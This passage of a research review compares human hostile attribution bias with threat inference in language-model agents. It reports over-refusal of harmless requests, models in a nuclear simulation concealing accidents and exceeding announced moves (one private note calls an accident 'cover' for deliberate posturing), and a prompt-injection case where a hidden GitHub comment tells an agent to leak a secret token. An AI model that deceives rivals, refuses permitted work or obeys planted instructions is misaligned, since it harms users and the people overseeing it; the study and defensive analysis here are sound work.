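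The study also differs from the situations in which psychologists usually measure hostile attribution. Dr Bauer did nothing to the reader, whereas a child in Dodge's experiments had just lost a puzzle. Many people admire whistleblowers, so a model that is charitable about exposing fraud may be less charitable about a shove. Stephan's story is too similar to Dr Bauer's to be much of a second test. The researchers could probe only Gemma, because outsiders can't examine Claude's internal activity, so the Claude models' low ratings could have a different cause.

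### Sensible people and lucky people

A model might also see little spite because it assumes people act for sensible reasons. Liu and colleagues asked several models, all now old, to predict people's choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* (2025) reports a newer study in which AI systems also overestimated how strategic people are.

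People make a similar assumption about one another. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's inferences about someone's preferences, based on that person's choices, with people's inferences and found a correlation of 0.97. The models seem to have learned how people explain each other's behavior better than they learned how people behave. That could matter a lot for hostile attribution, which is a way of explaining other people's behavior.

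Assuming that people act rationally could make a language model either more or less likely to see hostile intent. Suppose a boy knocks a girl down. A model that assumes he is rational would think it less likely that he did it out of pointless spite. But it would also think it less likely that he tripped over a bag, and if it rules out an accident, it will conclude that he meant to do it.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that in economic and financial decisions, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. This may not extend to hostile attribution, even though it is a belief, because an ambiguous provocation doesn't have a right answer for a model to learn, as a question about probability usually does.

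Models could also inherit the habit of explaining the same behaviour differently for different groups. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, gave three models about 140,000 prompts in which a named person succeeded or failed at something. The models chose between effort, ability, task difficulty and luck to explain the outcome. The score was the total probability a model gave to effort and ability minus the total it gave to difficulty and luck. A model that gave effort 0.5, ability 0.2, difficulty 0.2 and luck 0.1 would score 0.4, meaning it mostly credited or blamed the person.

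The scores varied by gender, race, religion and nationality. Raj and colleagues conclude that the models favour dominant groups, but some of their results don't fit that conclusion. The models gave Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women more personal credit than men from the same groups, and they tended to attribute both white and black men's successes to circumstances. Aya Expanse 8B relied heavily on luck and difficulty as explanations, while Qwen 32B relied more on effort. The results suggest that the models' attributions depend on group, but not that the models simply copy Pettigrew's ultimate attribution error. The study covered exams and competitions, so it can't show whether a model would interpret a black man's shove as Duncan's students did.

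### Refusing harmless requests

Chatbots sometimes treat harmless users as if they were dangerous. XSTest, an early test of this, contains 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer program. In August 2026, Jordan gave six recent models the prompts from ten public tests and found that the older tests of this kind had become almost too easy to reveal a problem (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026).

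Models can be more prone to refuse harmless requests when the requests are specialised. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models requests for help with protein design that varied in biological risk. One of the harmless requests was for a protein that binds to a human protein, for use in drug research. Across all levels of risk, the models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. A third of the requests were harmless, so the model with the highest rate must have refused more than four in five of those. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others.

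A model can refuse without believing that the user is malicious, even though the refusal looks like hostile attribution. Suppose that helping one attacker would be 999 times as bad as turning away one honest researcher. By the rule used for the corridor knocks, the model should refuse whenever the chance that the user is an attacker is above 0.1 percent, even if nearly everyone it turns away is honest.

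Jordan's results also suggest that refusals depend more on the danger of the answer than on suspicion of the person asking. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The refusals disappeared in 263 cases. Jordan also cites Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

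Some refusals may involve very little judgement. Weidener and colleagues classified refusals by reason, and 99.8 percent of those from Anthropic's models fell into the same category. They think a few standard templates are responsible, and that the cause may lie as much in the service around the models as in the models.

A model that refuses more requests isn't necessarily better at detecting danger. Weidener and colleagues measured detection with Youden's J, which here is roughly the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching risky requests. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often.

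Post-training is one source of unwarranted suspicion in language models. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on refusals that gave only a reason answered more harmless requests than models trained on refusals that also included an outright statement of refusal. A developer can therefore make a model treat users more or less suspiciously by changing the wording of its training examples, even if people's suspicions of one another play no part.

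Language models take over some human biases, but the presence of one bias doesn't reliably predict another. Fine-tuned Gemma models called harmful side effects intentional more than people did, while a later Gemma model attributed a wish to harm less than people did, although both are judgements about why someone did harm. Researchers therefore have to measure hostile attribution separately. A good test would direct the provocation at the model itself and include clearly hostile and clearly accidental versions, to distinguish a model that judges intent accurately from one that tends to assume good intent.

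## How language-model agents respond to unexplained provocation

The models that Wu and Shi tested attributed less malice to a whistleblower than people did, but the whistleblower had done nothing to them. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put language models in a position closer to that of Dodge's boys. The models led rival nuclear powers through a crisis, and sometimes one power suffered an attack that the model leading the other had not chosen.

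GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, lasting 329 turns in total. Newer models have since replaced all three. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intended move, and then chose its actual move. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides' moves took effect at the same time. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

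Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even the mildest, which was to announce that nuclear weapons were under consideration, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the simulation would replace it with a move one to three steps more extreme. The model learned that this was an accident, but its rival saw only the harsher move. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling the rival about the accident, but none ever did. In one game, Claude wrote in its private notes that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

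### Blaming the rival for an accident

Payne reports that the models interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. He calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. He gives two examples but doesn't say how often this happened. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude had "a consistent escalation bias". After another, Gemini wrote that Claude had done more than it announced on four of the previous five turns, and that this showed it was "willing to shatter international norms".

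Neither example is clearly a mistake. Even if every turn had a 15 percent chance of an accident, four or more accidents in five turns would happen only about once in 450 times. Gemini was therefore almost certainly right that Claude had meant at least some of those escalations. In the lower nuclear range, 70 percent of Claude's actions went further than it had announced. Given that record, assuming that another escalation was deliberate shows little hostile attribution bias.

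Payne's figures imply that, across all the games, models went well beyond their announcements about 105 times. At most 46 of these were accidents, so at least 56 percent were deliberate. A well-calibrated rival would have judged such a move more likely to be deliberate, without ruling out an accident. Two quotations aren't enough to tell how often the models reasoned this way.

People also mistake accidents for deliberate choices. GPT-5.2 twice started an all-out nuclear war by accident after choosing a less extreme action. Payne explains this in his main text, but writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war.

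### Who expected too much aggression?

The forecasts are a more systematic measure, because Payne could compare each one with what the rival then did. A positive average error means that the rival was more aggressive than the model had forecast:

| Model | Average error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
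| Gemini 3 Flash | −55 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' aggression, Gemini overestimated it, and Claude did neither on average. Only Gemini's errors resemble hostile attribution at all, and it was sometimes too trusting. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

The accidents distort these averages a little because they made rivals' moves more extreme than intended. They add roughly 14 points to the average error (46 accidents of about two steps each, spread over some 650 forecasts). Compared with what their rivals actually chose, all three models were therefore slightly more suspicious than the table shows. Each model also mostly played the other two, so some of the differences between the models may come from differences in their opponents.

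A forecast of aggression is weak evidence of motive, because a rival can escalate out of fear. In one game whose prompt included a warning of an imminent nuclear attack, Claude wrote that both sides "may be misreading defensive preparations" as preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated. In another game with the same warning, Gemini launched an all-out strike by the fourth turn.

### Points for escalating

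A model in this simulation had good reason to escalate even if it thought its rival was peaceful. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a five-point lead won the game outright.

GPT-5.2's results suggest that incentives mattered a lot. In games without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent. Before one nuclear strike, it wrote that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", which is a reason to attack regardless of the rival's intentions. The deadline games also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

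The prompts also included judgments of the opposing leaders. One state's briefing described the opposing leader as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and having a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. GPT-5.2 later attributed "erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance" to Gemini. Payne includes this among the assessments that "emerged organically", but GPT-5.2 was mostly repeating its briefing.

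Payne replies to this kind of objection that each model played both states, and that models with identical briefings behaved very differently. So the briefings didn't fully determine the models' behavior. But every game included a hostile description of the rival, so the results can't show how suspicious the models would have been without one.

### Nuclear questions without a game

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models without the points. They used multiple-choice questions about what a state should do, including 76 scenarios about escalation, and asked every version of each question five times. The models included GPT-5.2 again, along with two newer ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

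In the escalation scenarios, Claude chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 10 percent of the time, Gemini 13 percent and GPT-5.2 15 percent. Across all eight models, the range was 8 to 23 percent. Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. In Payne's simulation, at least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 percent of games. Some of that difference is unsurprising, because a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon during a game but only one when answering a question. But the difference also fits the idea that the game's rules encouraged escalation.

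The benchmark records what a model would do but not what intent it attributes to the other side, so it can't measure hostile attribution. Some scenarios also leave little to interpret. In one, an enemy has already destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes.

The models' choices depended heavily on which country the prompt had them advise. They chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. They may have been following what they knew of each country's policies. In a follow-up check, for instance, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

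Jensen and colleagues also tried making the threat sound worse by adding one sentence saying that the state's survival was at risk and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This reliably increased nuclear choices in three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The two sentences always appeared together, so the models may have responded to the suggestion of a strike rather than to the threat.

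Repeating the questions showed that, for 24 percent of the escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Payne's study included only 21 games, so some of the differences between its models could be due to chance.

### Mistaking a mirror for an enemy

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) measured belief and action separately. They had one fairly small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, play 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player earned nothing. The opponent followed one of five fixed rules, which the model had to work out from the last ten rounds.

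The model reasoned in writing before each move. After every sentence, the researchers cut the reasoning short and asked two multiple-choice questions: which rule the opponent was following, and whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer.

The best response to tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the model's previous move, is to cooperate. But the model increasingly took this opponent for one that always defects. The average probability it gave to tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, and the model's own probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. Reasoning made its play worse, lowering its probability of cooperating from 0.71 before it had written anything to 0.35 when it had finished. In 95 percent of the rounds where it ended up wrong about the opponent's rule, it had been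 right earlier in its reasoning.

Tit-for-tat never defects first, so every defection the model saw copied one of its own. Like the suspicious girl in the corridor, the model had created the evidence for its suspicion. After ten rounds of mutual defection, it also couldn't tell whether its opponent was playing tit-for-tat or always defecting, because both would have made the same moves. Its belief about which opponent it faced then had to depend on its prior.

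The agent could have cooperated once to see whether its opponent was playing tit-for-tat or would never cooperate. With a 70 percent chance of another round after each one, the agent would lose 1 point by testing an opponent that never cooperated and gain about 3.6 by testing one that played tit-for-tat. The test is worth trying whenever the probability of tit-for-tat is above 1 ÷ (1 + 3.6), or about 22 percent.

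This is the best evidence among these studies that a model can act on an overly hostile view of an opponent. The model's belief also tended to change before its intended action did. But "always defects" is a prediction about behaviour, and a player might always defect out of caution. The written reasoning sometimes included a hostile motive as well. In one round, the model considered tit-for-tat, then switched to the idea that its opponent was "trying to exploit my behavior".

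The payoffs also encouraged defection. Defecting always earns more in a single round, so it is a natural choice for a model that can't identify its opponent. The model also tended to defect against an opponent who moved at random, where defecting was the right choice. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested only one model, and larger ones might handle tit-for-tat better.

### Agents told to be selfish

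In *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the hostility came largely from the roles the researchers gave the agents. They simulated a small hunter-gatherer society with eight agents, most often running on GPT-5-mini. They told two agents to care only about themselves, two to care about their families, two to care about those who cared in return, and two to care about everyone.

In rare cases, selfish agents attacked each other first when food was scarce. They reasoned that another selfish agent would neither help them nor share, and so was a deadly competitor. The researchers ran this condition only four times.

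Each of these agents could see the others' types, and the other selfish agent really did care only about itself, so they weren't misreading anyone. Aggression could also benefit an agent, because a successful robber took health points from the victim and a failed attack brought no automatic retaliation.

The condition in which Zhou and colleagues hid the agents' types is more relevant to hostile attribution. Agents had to judge each other by behaviour, and those who cared only about reciprocators sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones. This error led them to cooperate with fewer agents rather than to attack.

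### Someone cuts in line

Myers and Gao (2025), in *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, gave language models a questionnaire designed for humans about everyday conflicts. In one of its ten stories, a man with a full shopping cart cuts in front of you in a slow queue. When the models could choose from ten responses, ranging from ignoring him to hitting him, they always picked the most passive ones.

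To look for hidden tendencies, the researchers then calculated the probability that each of five of the six models assigned to pacifist, non-violent and violent sample replies. The violent reply was the most probable 13 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 77 percent for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Myers and Gao conclude that models "camouflage their internal violent tendencies".

That conclusion is too strong, because the probability a model assigns to a sentence can depend on the sentence's length and wording as well as on whether the model would recommend the act. The prompts also told the models to answer as a person of a particular race, age and home town, so a model might assign a high probability to a violent reply from a 15-year-old from Miami without being inclined to give that reply itself.

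The questionnaire asks what the respondent would do, not why the man cut in. Even so, the DeepSeek model that had ranked violence highest offered a non-hostile explanation in one published answer: "Maybe he didn't notice the line or is in a hurry." One answer proves little, but it shows why measuring violent replies can't replace measuring whether a model assumes hostile intent.

### Same act, same points, different evidence

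An experiment could separate the effect of a hostile reading from the effects of the payoffs and the role by changing only the evidence of intent behind the same act. Payne has published his code, so someone could adapt his simulation to stop a game just after a rival goes further than it announced, then restart it from that point many times.

In each trial, the model would get one of three reports from a source it had reason to trust: the rival's leader ordered the move, the launch system malfunctioned, or nobody knows the cause. The rival shouldn't supply the explanation, because a rival that lies about its plans might also lie about its accidents. The damage, the scoring and the description of the rival would stay the same across all three reports.

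In half the runs, the researchers would ask the model how likely it was that the move was deliberate. In the other half, they would ask only for its next move, because asking about intent might suggest it, as it may have with the Brazilian four-year-olds.

The researchers should also tell the model how often accidents happen, so that the unexplained case has a right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival deliberately exceeds its announcements on 20 percent of turns and does so by accident on 10 percent of the remaining turns. Then the probability that an unexplained escalation was deliberate is 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.08), or 71 percent. An answer of 95 percent would be too hostile a reading, and one of 40 percent would be too charitable.

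A model that retaliated as often after a malfunction as after an order would not be responding to intent. The researchers could then remove the reward for escalating and, separately, the hostile description of the rival to see which caused the retaliation. If the model instead did not retaliate after a malfunction, but did after an unexplained move while correctly putting the odds at 71 percent, it would have a low threshold for retaliating rather than a hostile attribution bias. Dodge's experiment offers a human comparison for the malfunction report because none of the boys, aggressive or not, retaliated after the benign recording.

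## Differences between hostile attribution in people and threat inference in AI agents

An AI agent that treats an accident as an attack makes the same mistake as a girl who thinks a boy meant to knock her down when he had only tripped into her. But research on people can help predict when an agent will make this mistake only if the mistake has similar causes in people and agents.

### Where the expectation comes from

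A child's prior expectation of hostility comes at least partly from how other people have treated that child, although the evidence is mixed. *A Systematic Review of the Evidence for Impaired Cognitive Theory of Mind* covers seven studies of how maltreated children explain ambiguous acts, only three of which found a hostile attribution bias. The evidence on perception is clearer. According to *Mechanisms linking childhood trauma exposure and psychopathology*, children who have experienced trauma can recognise anger or fear from less visual information than other children, and this sensitivity lasts into adulthood.

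People can come to expect hostility after being hit, but a language model's expectation of hostility comes from its training text, post-training and prompt. A single sentence in the prompt can affect it. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) simulated a town of 25 agents divided into two groups and repeatedly inserted beliefs such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B" into what the agents perceived and remembered. Agents with this belief committed more hostile acts, although the belief didn't depend on anything Group B had done.

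Childhood maltreatment is therefore a poor precedent for a suspicious agent. Snyder and Swann's noise-weapon experiment is a much better one, because a false questionnaire led those men to expect hostility within a few minutes. Experience within a task also affects agents, as it does children. In the simulated town, agents that had friendly contact with the other group were less hostile in the following hour, even though the researchers kept telling these agents that they felt threatened.

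### Does a model have anything like anger?

Verhoef and colleagues think that hostile attribution is most closely linked to aggression when children are emotionally involved. Anger may also prolong suspicion. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Hostile attribution bias and angry rumination*, surveyed 941 Chinese students twice, six months apart. Students who showed more hostile attribution in the first survey brooded slightly more on angry events by the second (standardised effect 0.10). The effect of brooding on later hostile attribution was 0.05 and just missed significance.

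A boy who is furious about losing a prize may want somebody to blame, and so be readier to believe that his rival made him lose on purpose. Psychologists call it motivated inference when what a person wants affects what he concludes. In *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) tested for the hopeful form, wishful thinking. They told four models that simulations put the probability of some outcome at, say, 50 percent, then asked how likely it was. In some prompts, the model played a character who badly wanted or dreaded the outcome.

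Without a role, the models gave probabilities of about 50 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.7, playing a character with a stake in a football match, gave a probability of 66.5 percent for an outcome the character longed for and 40 percent for one the character dreaded. DeepSeek V3 showed a similar bias about Quidditch, the sport in the Harry Potter books. But no model showed the bias when asked about drawing balls from an urn.

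In a second experiment with more models, the researchers told the models that the character felt "really hopeful" and asked them to consider human biases. Three models then showed wishful thinking even about the urn. However, three also raised their estimates when the character had nothing at stake, so they may have been acting out the word "hopeful" rather than favouring an outcome. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning with ten models. It also found that models without an assigned persona did not reason as people do when they want a particular conclusion.

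Neither study tested anger or judgments of intent, but they suggest that a model has no stake in an answer until the prompt gives it one. The best evidence against this comes from *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Four models and more than 1,000 people watched one player divide 30 points with another, and could pay to punish an unfair split. Before deciding, they rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. The correlation between pleasant feelings and punishment was −0.19 among people and −0.73 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Asking for the ratings also made both people and models punish more, and the increase was larger in three of the four models than in people.

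The paper's causal evidence concerns the effect of asking a model to rate its feelings, although the paper presents it as evidence that emotions guide the model's decisions. Once a model has written that it feels bad, its next answer has to be consistent with that text, which favors punishing the other player. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character or a user. The split in the experiment was also obviously unfair, so nobody had to infer the other player's intent.

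Angry people retaliate, but the agents in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) mostly did not. In a game where players could punish one another, the punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment it gave in the next (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12). Because agents show nothing that clearly works like anger, the human precedent applies less well to them, at least when nobody has told them to play an angry character.

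### Stable people and changeable models

The hostile attribution scores of Wang's students correlated at 0.61 over six months. That is far from perfect, but students who were suspicious in the spring were likely to be suspicious in the autumn too.

A model's habits can change as soon as a developer rewrites its system prompt, the standing instructions that tell it what role to play. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment in which an Italian model's reasoning style and mathematical accuracy varied with its role. It sometimes came surprisingly close to the correct square root when playing a pirate. The paper also cites work in which models playing economic games cooperated more in English than in Arabic or Mandarin. A test of how suspicious a model is as a customer-service agent in English may therefore be a poor guide to how suspicious it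 is as a security guard in Arabic.

The effects of an assigned role can also fade during a conversation. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona were at first more likely to comply with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones than the same models without a persona. As conversations went on, their refusal rate for harmful requests moved back towards that of the models without a persona. But in conversations centred on the persona, they also refused more harmless requests over time, so an agent can grow more suspicious without provocation.

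A model is, however, more stable than a child in one respect. Dodge thinks that most children gradually learn to consider that a harm may have been an accident. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay the same while people use it. Unless the agent has a lasting memory, dealing with honest partners will not make it suspect the next one less often. Human research on lasting dispositions is therefore a poor guide to a model in general, but a better guide to a model that always has the same role.

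### One misreading in many copies

If one child misreads a bump in the corridor, the child next to her may well read it correctly. Copies of one model are much more likely to be wrong together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared the mistakes that agents running on the same model made on 50 questions, and found an average correlation of 0.68. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters that ten such agents are worth:

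10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 1.4

A market of ten honest copies answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly, no better than a single agent's 70.2 percent.

Mixing models from different companies may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures exaggerate how much the models share a bias, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answered about 50 percent would have almost perfectly correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and still found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

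All three papers are about questions with right answers rather than judgments about motives. If the pattern carries over to motives, the use of many copies of one model makes the human precedent more worrying. Nine copies of an agent that took a missing file for sabotage would mostly agree with it if asked for a second opinion. When a suspicious child retaliates at school, the other child is often calmer and lets it go, but a suspicious agent may be dealing with a copy of itself, which may retaliate in turn.

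### When strangers really do attack

Some AI agents have good reason to expect hostility. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in text that an agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 12,000 such instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages per million. The sites' own operators planted four-fifths of them, and many were meant to protect content or detect bots rather than do damage. The search relied on known phrases, so it will have missed instructions with unusual wording.

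Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, examined 142.7 million posts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and where AI agents now sort many of the reports. They found 43 hidden attacks on other people's agents, or one in 3.3 million posts. One was in an ordinary-looking report about Google's Gemini software, where a comment hidden from human readers contained an instruction for the project's agent to copy a secret access token to a place where a later step might reveal it.

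Nineteen of the 43 attacks were in projects belonging to six large technology organisations, so an agent that sorts reports for one of them should start with a higher prior probability of attack than most agents. The number of attacks may also be rising. Google saw a 32 percent increase in malicious instructions on web pages between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, although most of what Google found looked like experiments or pranks.

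How often attacks succeed depends on the model, the setting and the attacker's persistence. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the GitHub attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. In a coding environment, the same model resisted every attempt. The later Opus 5 resisted attacks in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder, but the true success rate could still be about 2 percent.

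These figures can justify a low threshold for treating content as a threat, because a leaked token may do enormous harm, while ignoring a suspicious comment usually does very little. They don't justify a high prior that the average web page or GitHub post is hostile. The agent may not have to judge anyone's intentions. When Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden comments before the models read the posts, none of the attacks worked.

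Their study also gives an example of a model mislabelling text as attacks. They used an OpenAI model to sort the hidden text, then checked its labels by hand. Of 1,019 posts it had labelled as attacks, only 32 were. Another 101 were notes that projects had left for their own agents, which resembled attacks because of their commanding tone. The model hadn't seen the whole post, so some of its mistakes reflect missing context. It had also labelled 11 real attacks as something milder. Google had the same problem when it scanned the web, where many apparent attacks were articles about prompt injection.

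### Mostly honest partners

Even a fairly good detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In a hypothetical example, a company tunes an agent in security exercises where one encounter in five is hostile. The agent raises an alarm in 90 percent of hostile encounters and 10 percent of honest ones. The company then deploys it among other firms' agents, where only one encounter in 100 is hostile.

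| Per 1,000 encounters | One in five hostile | One in 100 hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile encounters | 200 | 10 |
| Attacks caught | 180 | 9 |
| Attacks missed | 20 | 1 |
| False alarms | 80 | 99 |
| Alarms that are correct | 69% | 8% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, but the share of alarms that are false rises from less than half in the exercises to 11 out of 12 among mostly honest partners. If attacks were as rare as they are on GitHub, the same agent would raise about 330,000 false alarms for every attack it met.

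The company could choose a more trusting setting, at which the agent would raise an alarm in 60 percent of hostile encounters and 1 percent of honest ones. Among the honest partners, this would avoid 89 false alarms and miss three more attacks, so the trusting setting is better unless a missed attack is at least 30 times as bad as a false alarm. In the exercises, it would avoid 72 false alarms but miss 60 more attacks, so the suspicious setting is better if a missed attack is more than 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Whether the agent is well calibrated depends on how often its partners are hostile, as it did for the suspicious girl.

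False alarms can also raise the base rate of hostility, as they did for the suspicious girl in the corridor. If one in ten of the 99 wrongly accused partners retaliates, the agent will face about 20 hostile encounters instead of 10.

### What developers can correct

A developer who finds such a problem has options that a child's teacher lacks. If the agent reports a probability of hostility, the developer can change the threshold for acting on it without changing the agent's beliefs. The developer can also show the same act to a thousand fresh copies, none of which remembers the last trial. If the agent wrongly sees hostility 10 percent of the time, a thousand trials will usually measure that to within 2 percentage points. A child with the same rate who heard ten stories would give no hostile answers at all about a third of the time. (A thousand trials with one wording still measure the response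 to only that wording, so the developer has to vary it.)

Developers can also inspect and change a model's internals, as Wu and Shi did with Gemma's ratings of malice. In a similar study of behaviour, Abdurahman and colleagues had a model respond to members of another group with and without hostility, then calculated the average difference in its internal activity between the two. Adding this difference to the model's activity in new situations raised the hostility of its responses from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale.

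Making an agent less hostile would be more useful than making it more hostile, but the evidence that this works is much weaker. Subtracting the same difference lowered the score only to 1.40, though the score had little room to fall. The researchers also found this difference by telling the model to be hostile, so it may have little to do with whether a model sees hostility in others. Very strong changes sometimes produced incoherent text.

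These tools weaken the precedent in one way, because a suspicious model may not be as hard to change as a suspicious child. But the human trials do give a reason to check whether a model's actions change as well as its words. Computer training changed how people labelled faces and sentences, yet *The effects of cognitive bias modification on hostile interpretation bias* found little good evidence that it made them less aggressive. A model's actions can also differ from its words, as in Payne's nuclear simulation, where Claude often went further than it had announced.

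A developer could train an agent to answer "probably an accident" whenever a partner's file goes missing, and the agent would score better on every test of its stated judgements. But if it kept locking the partner out of the system, the partner would be no better off.
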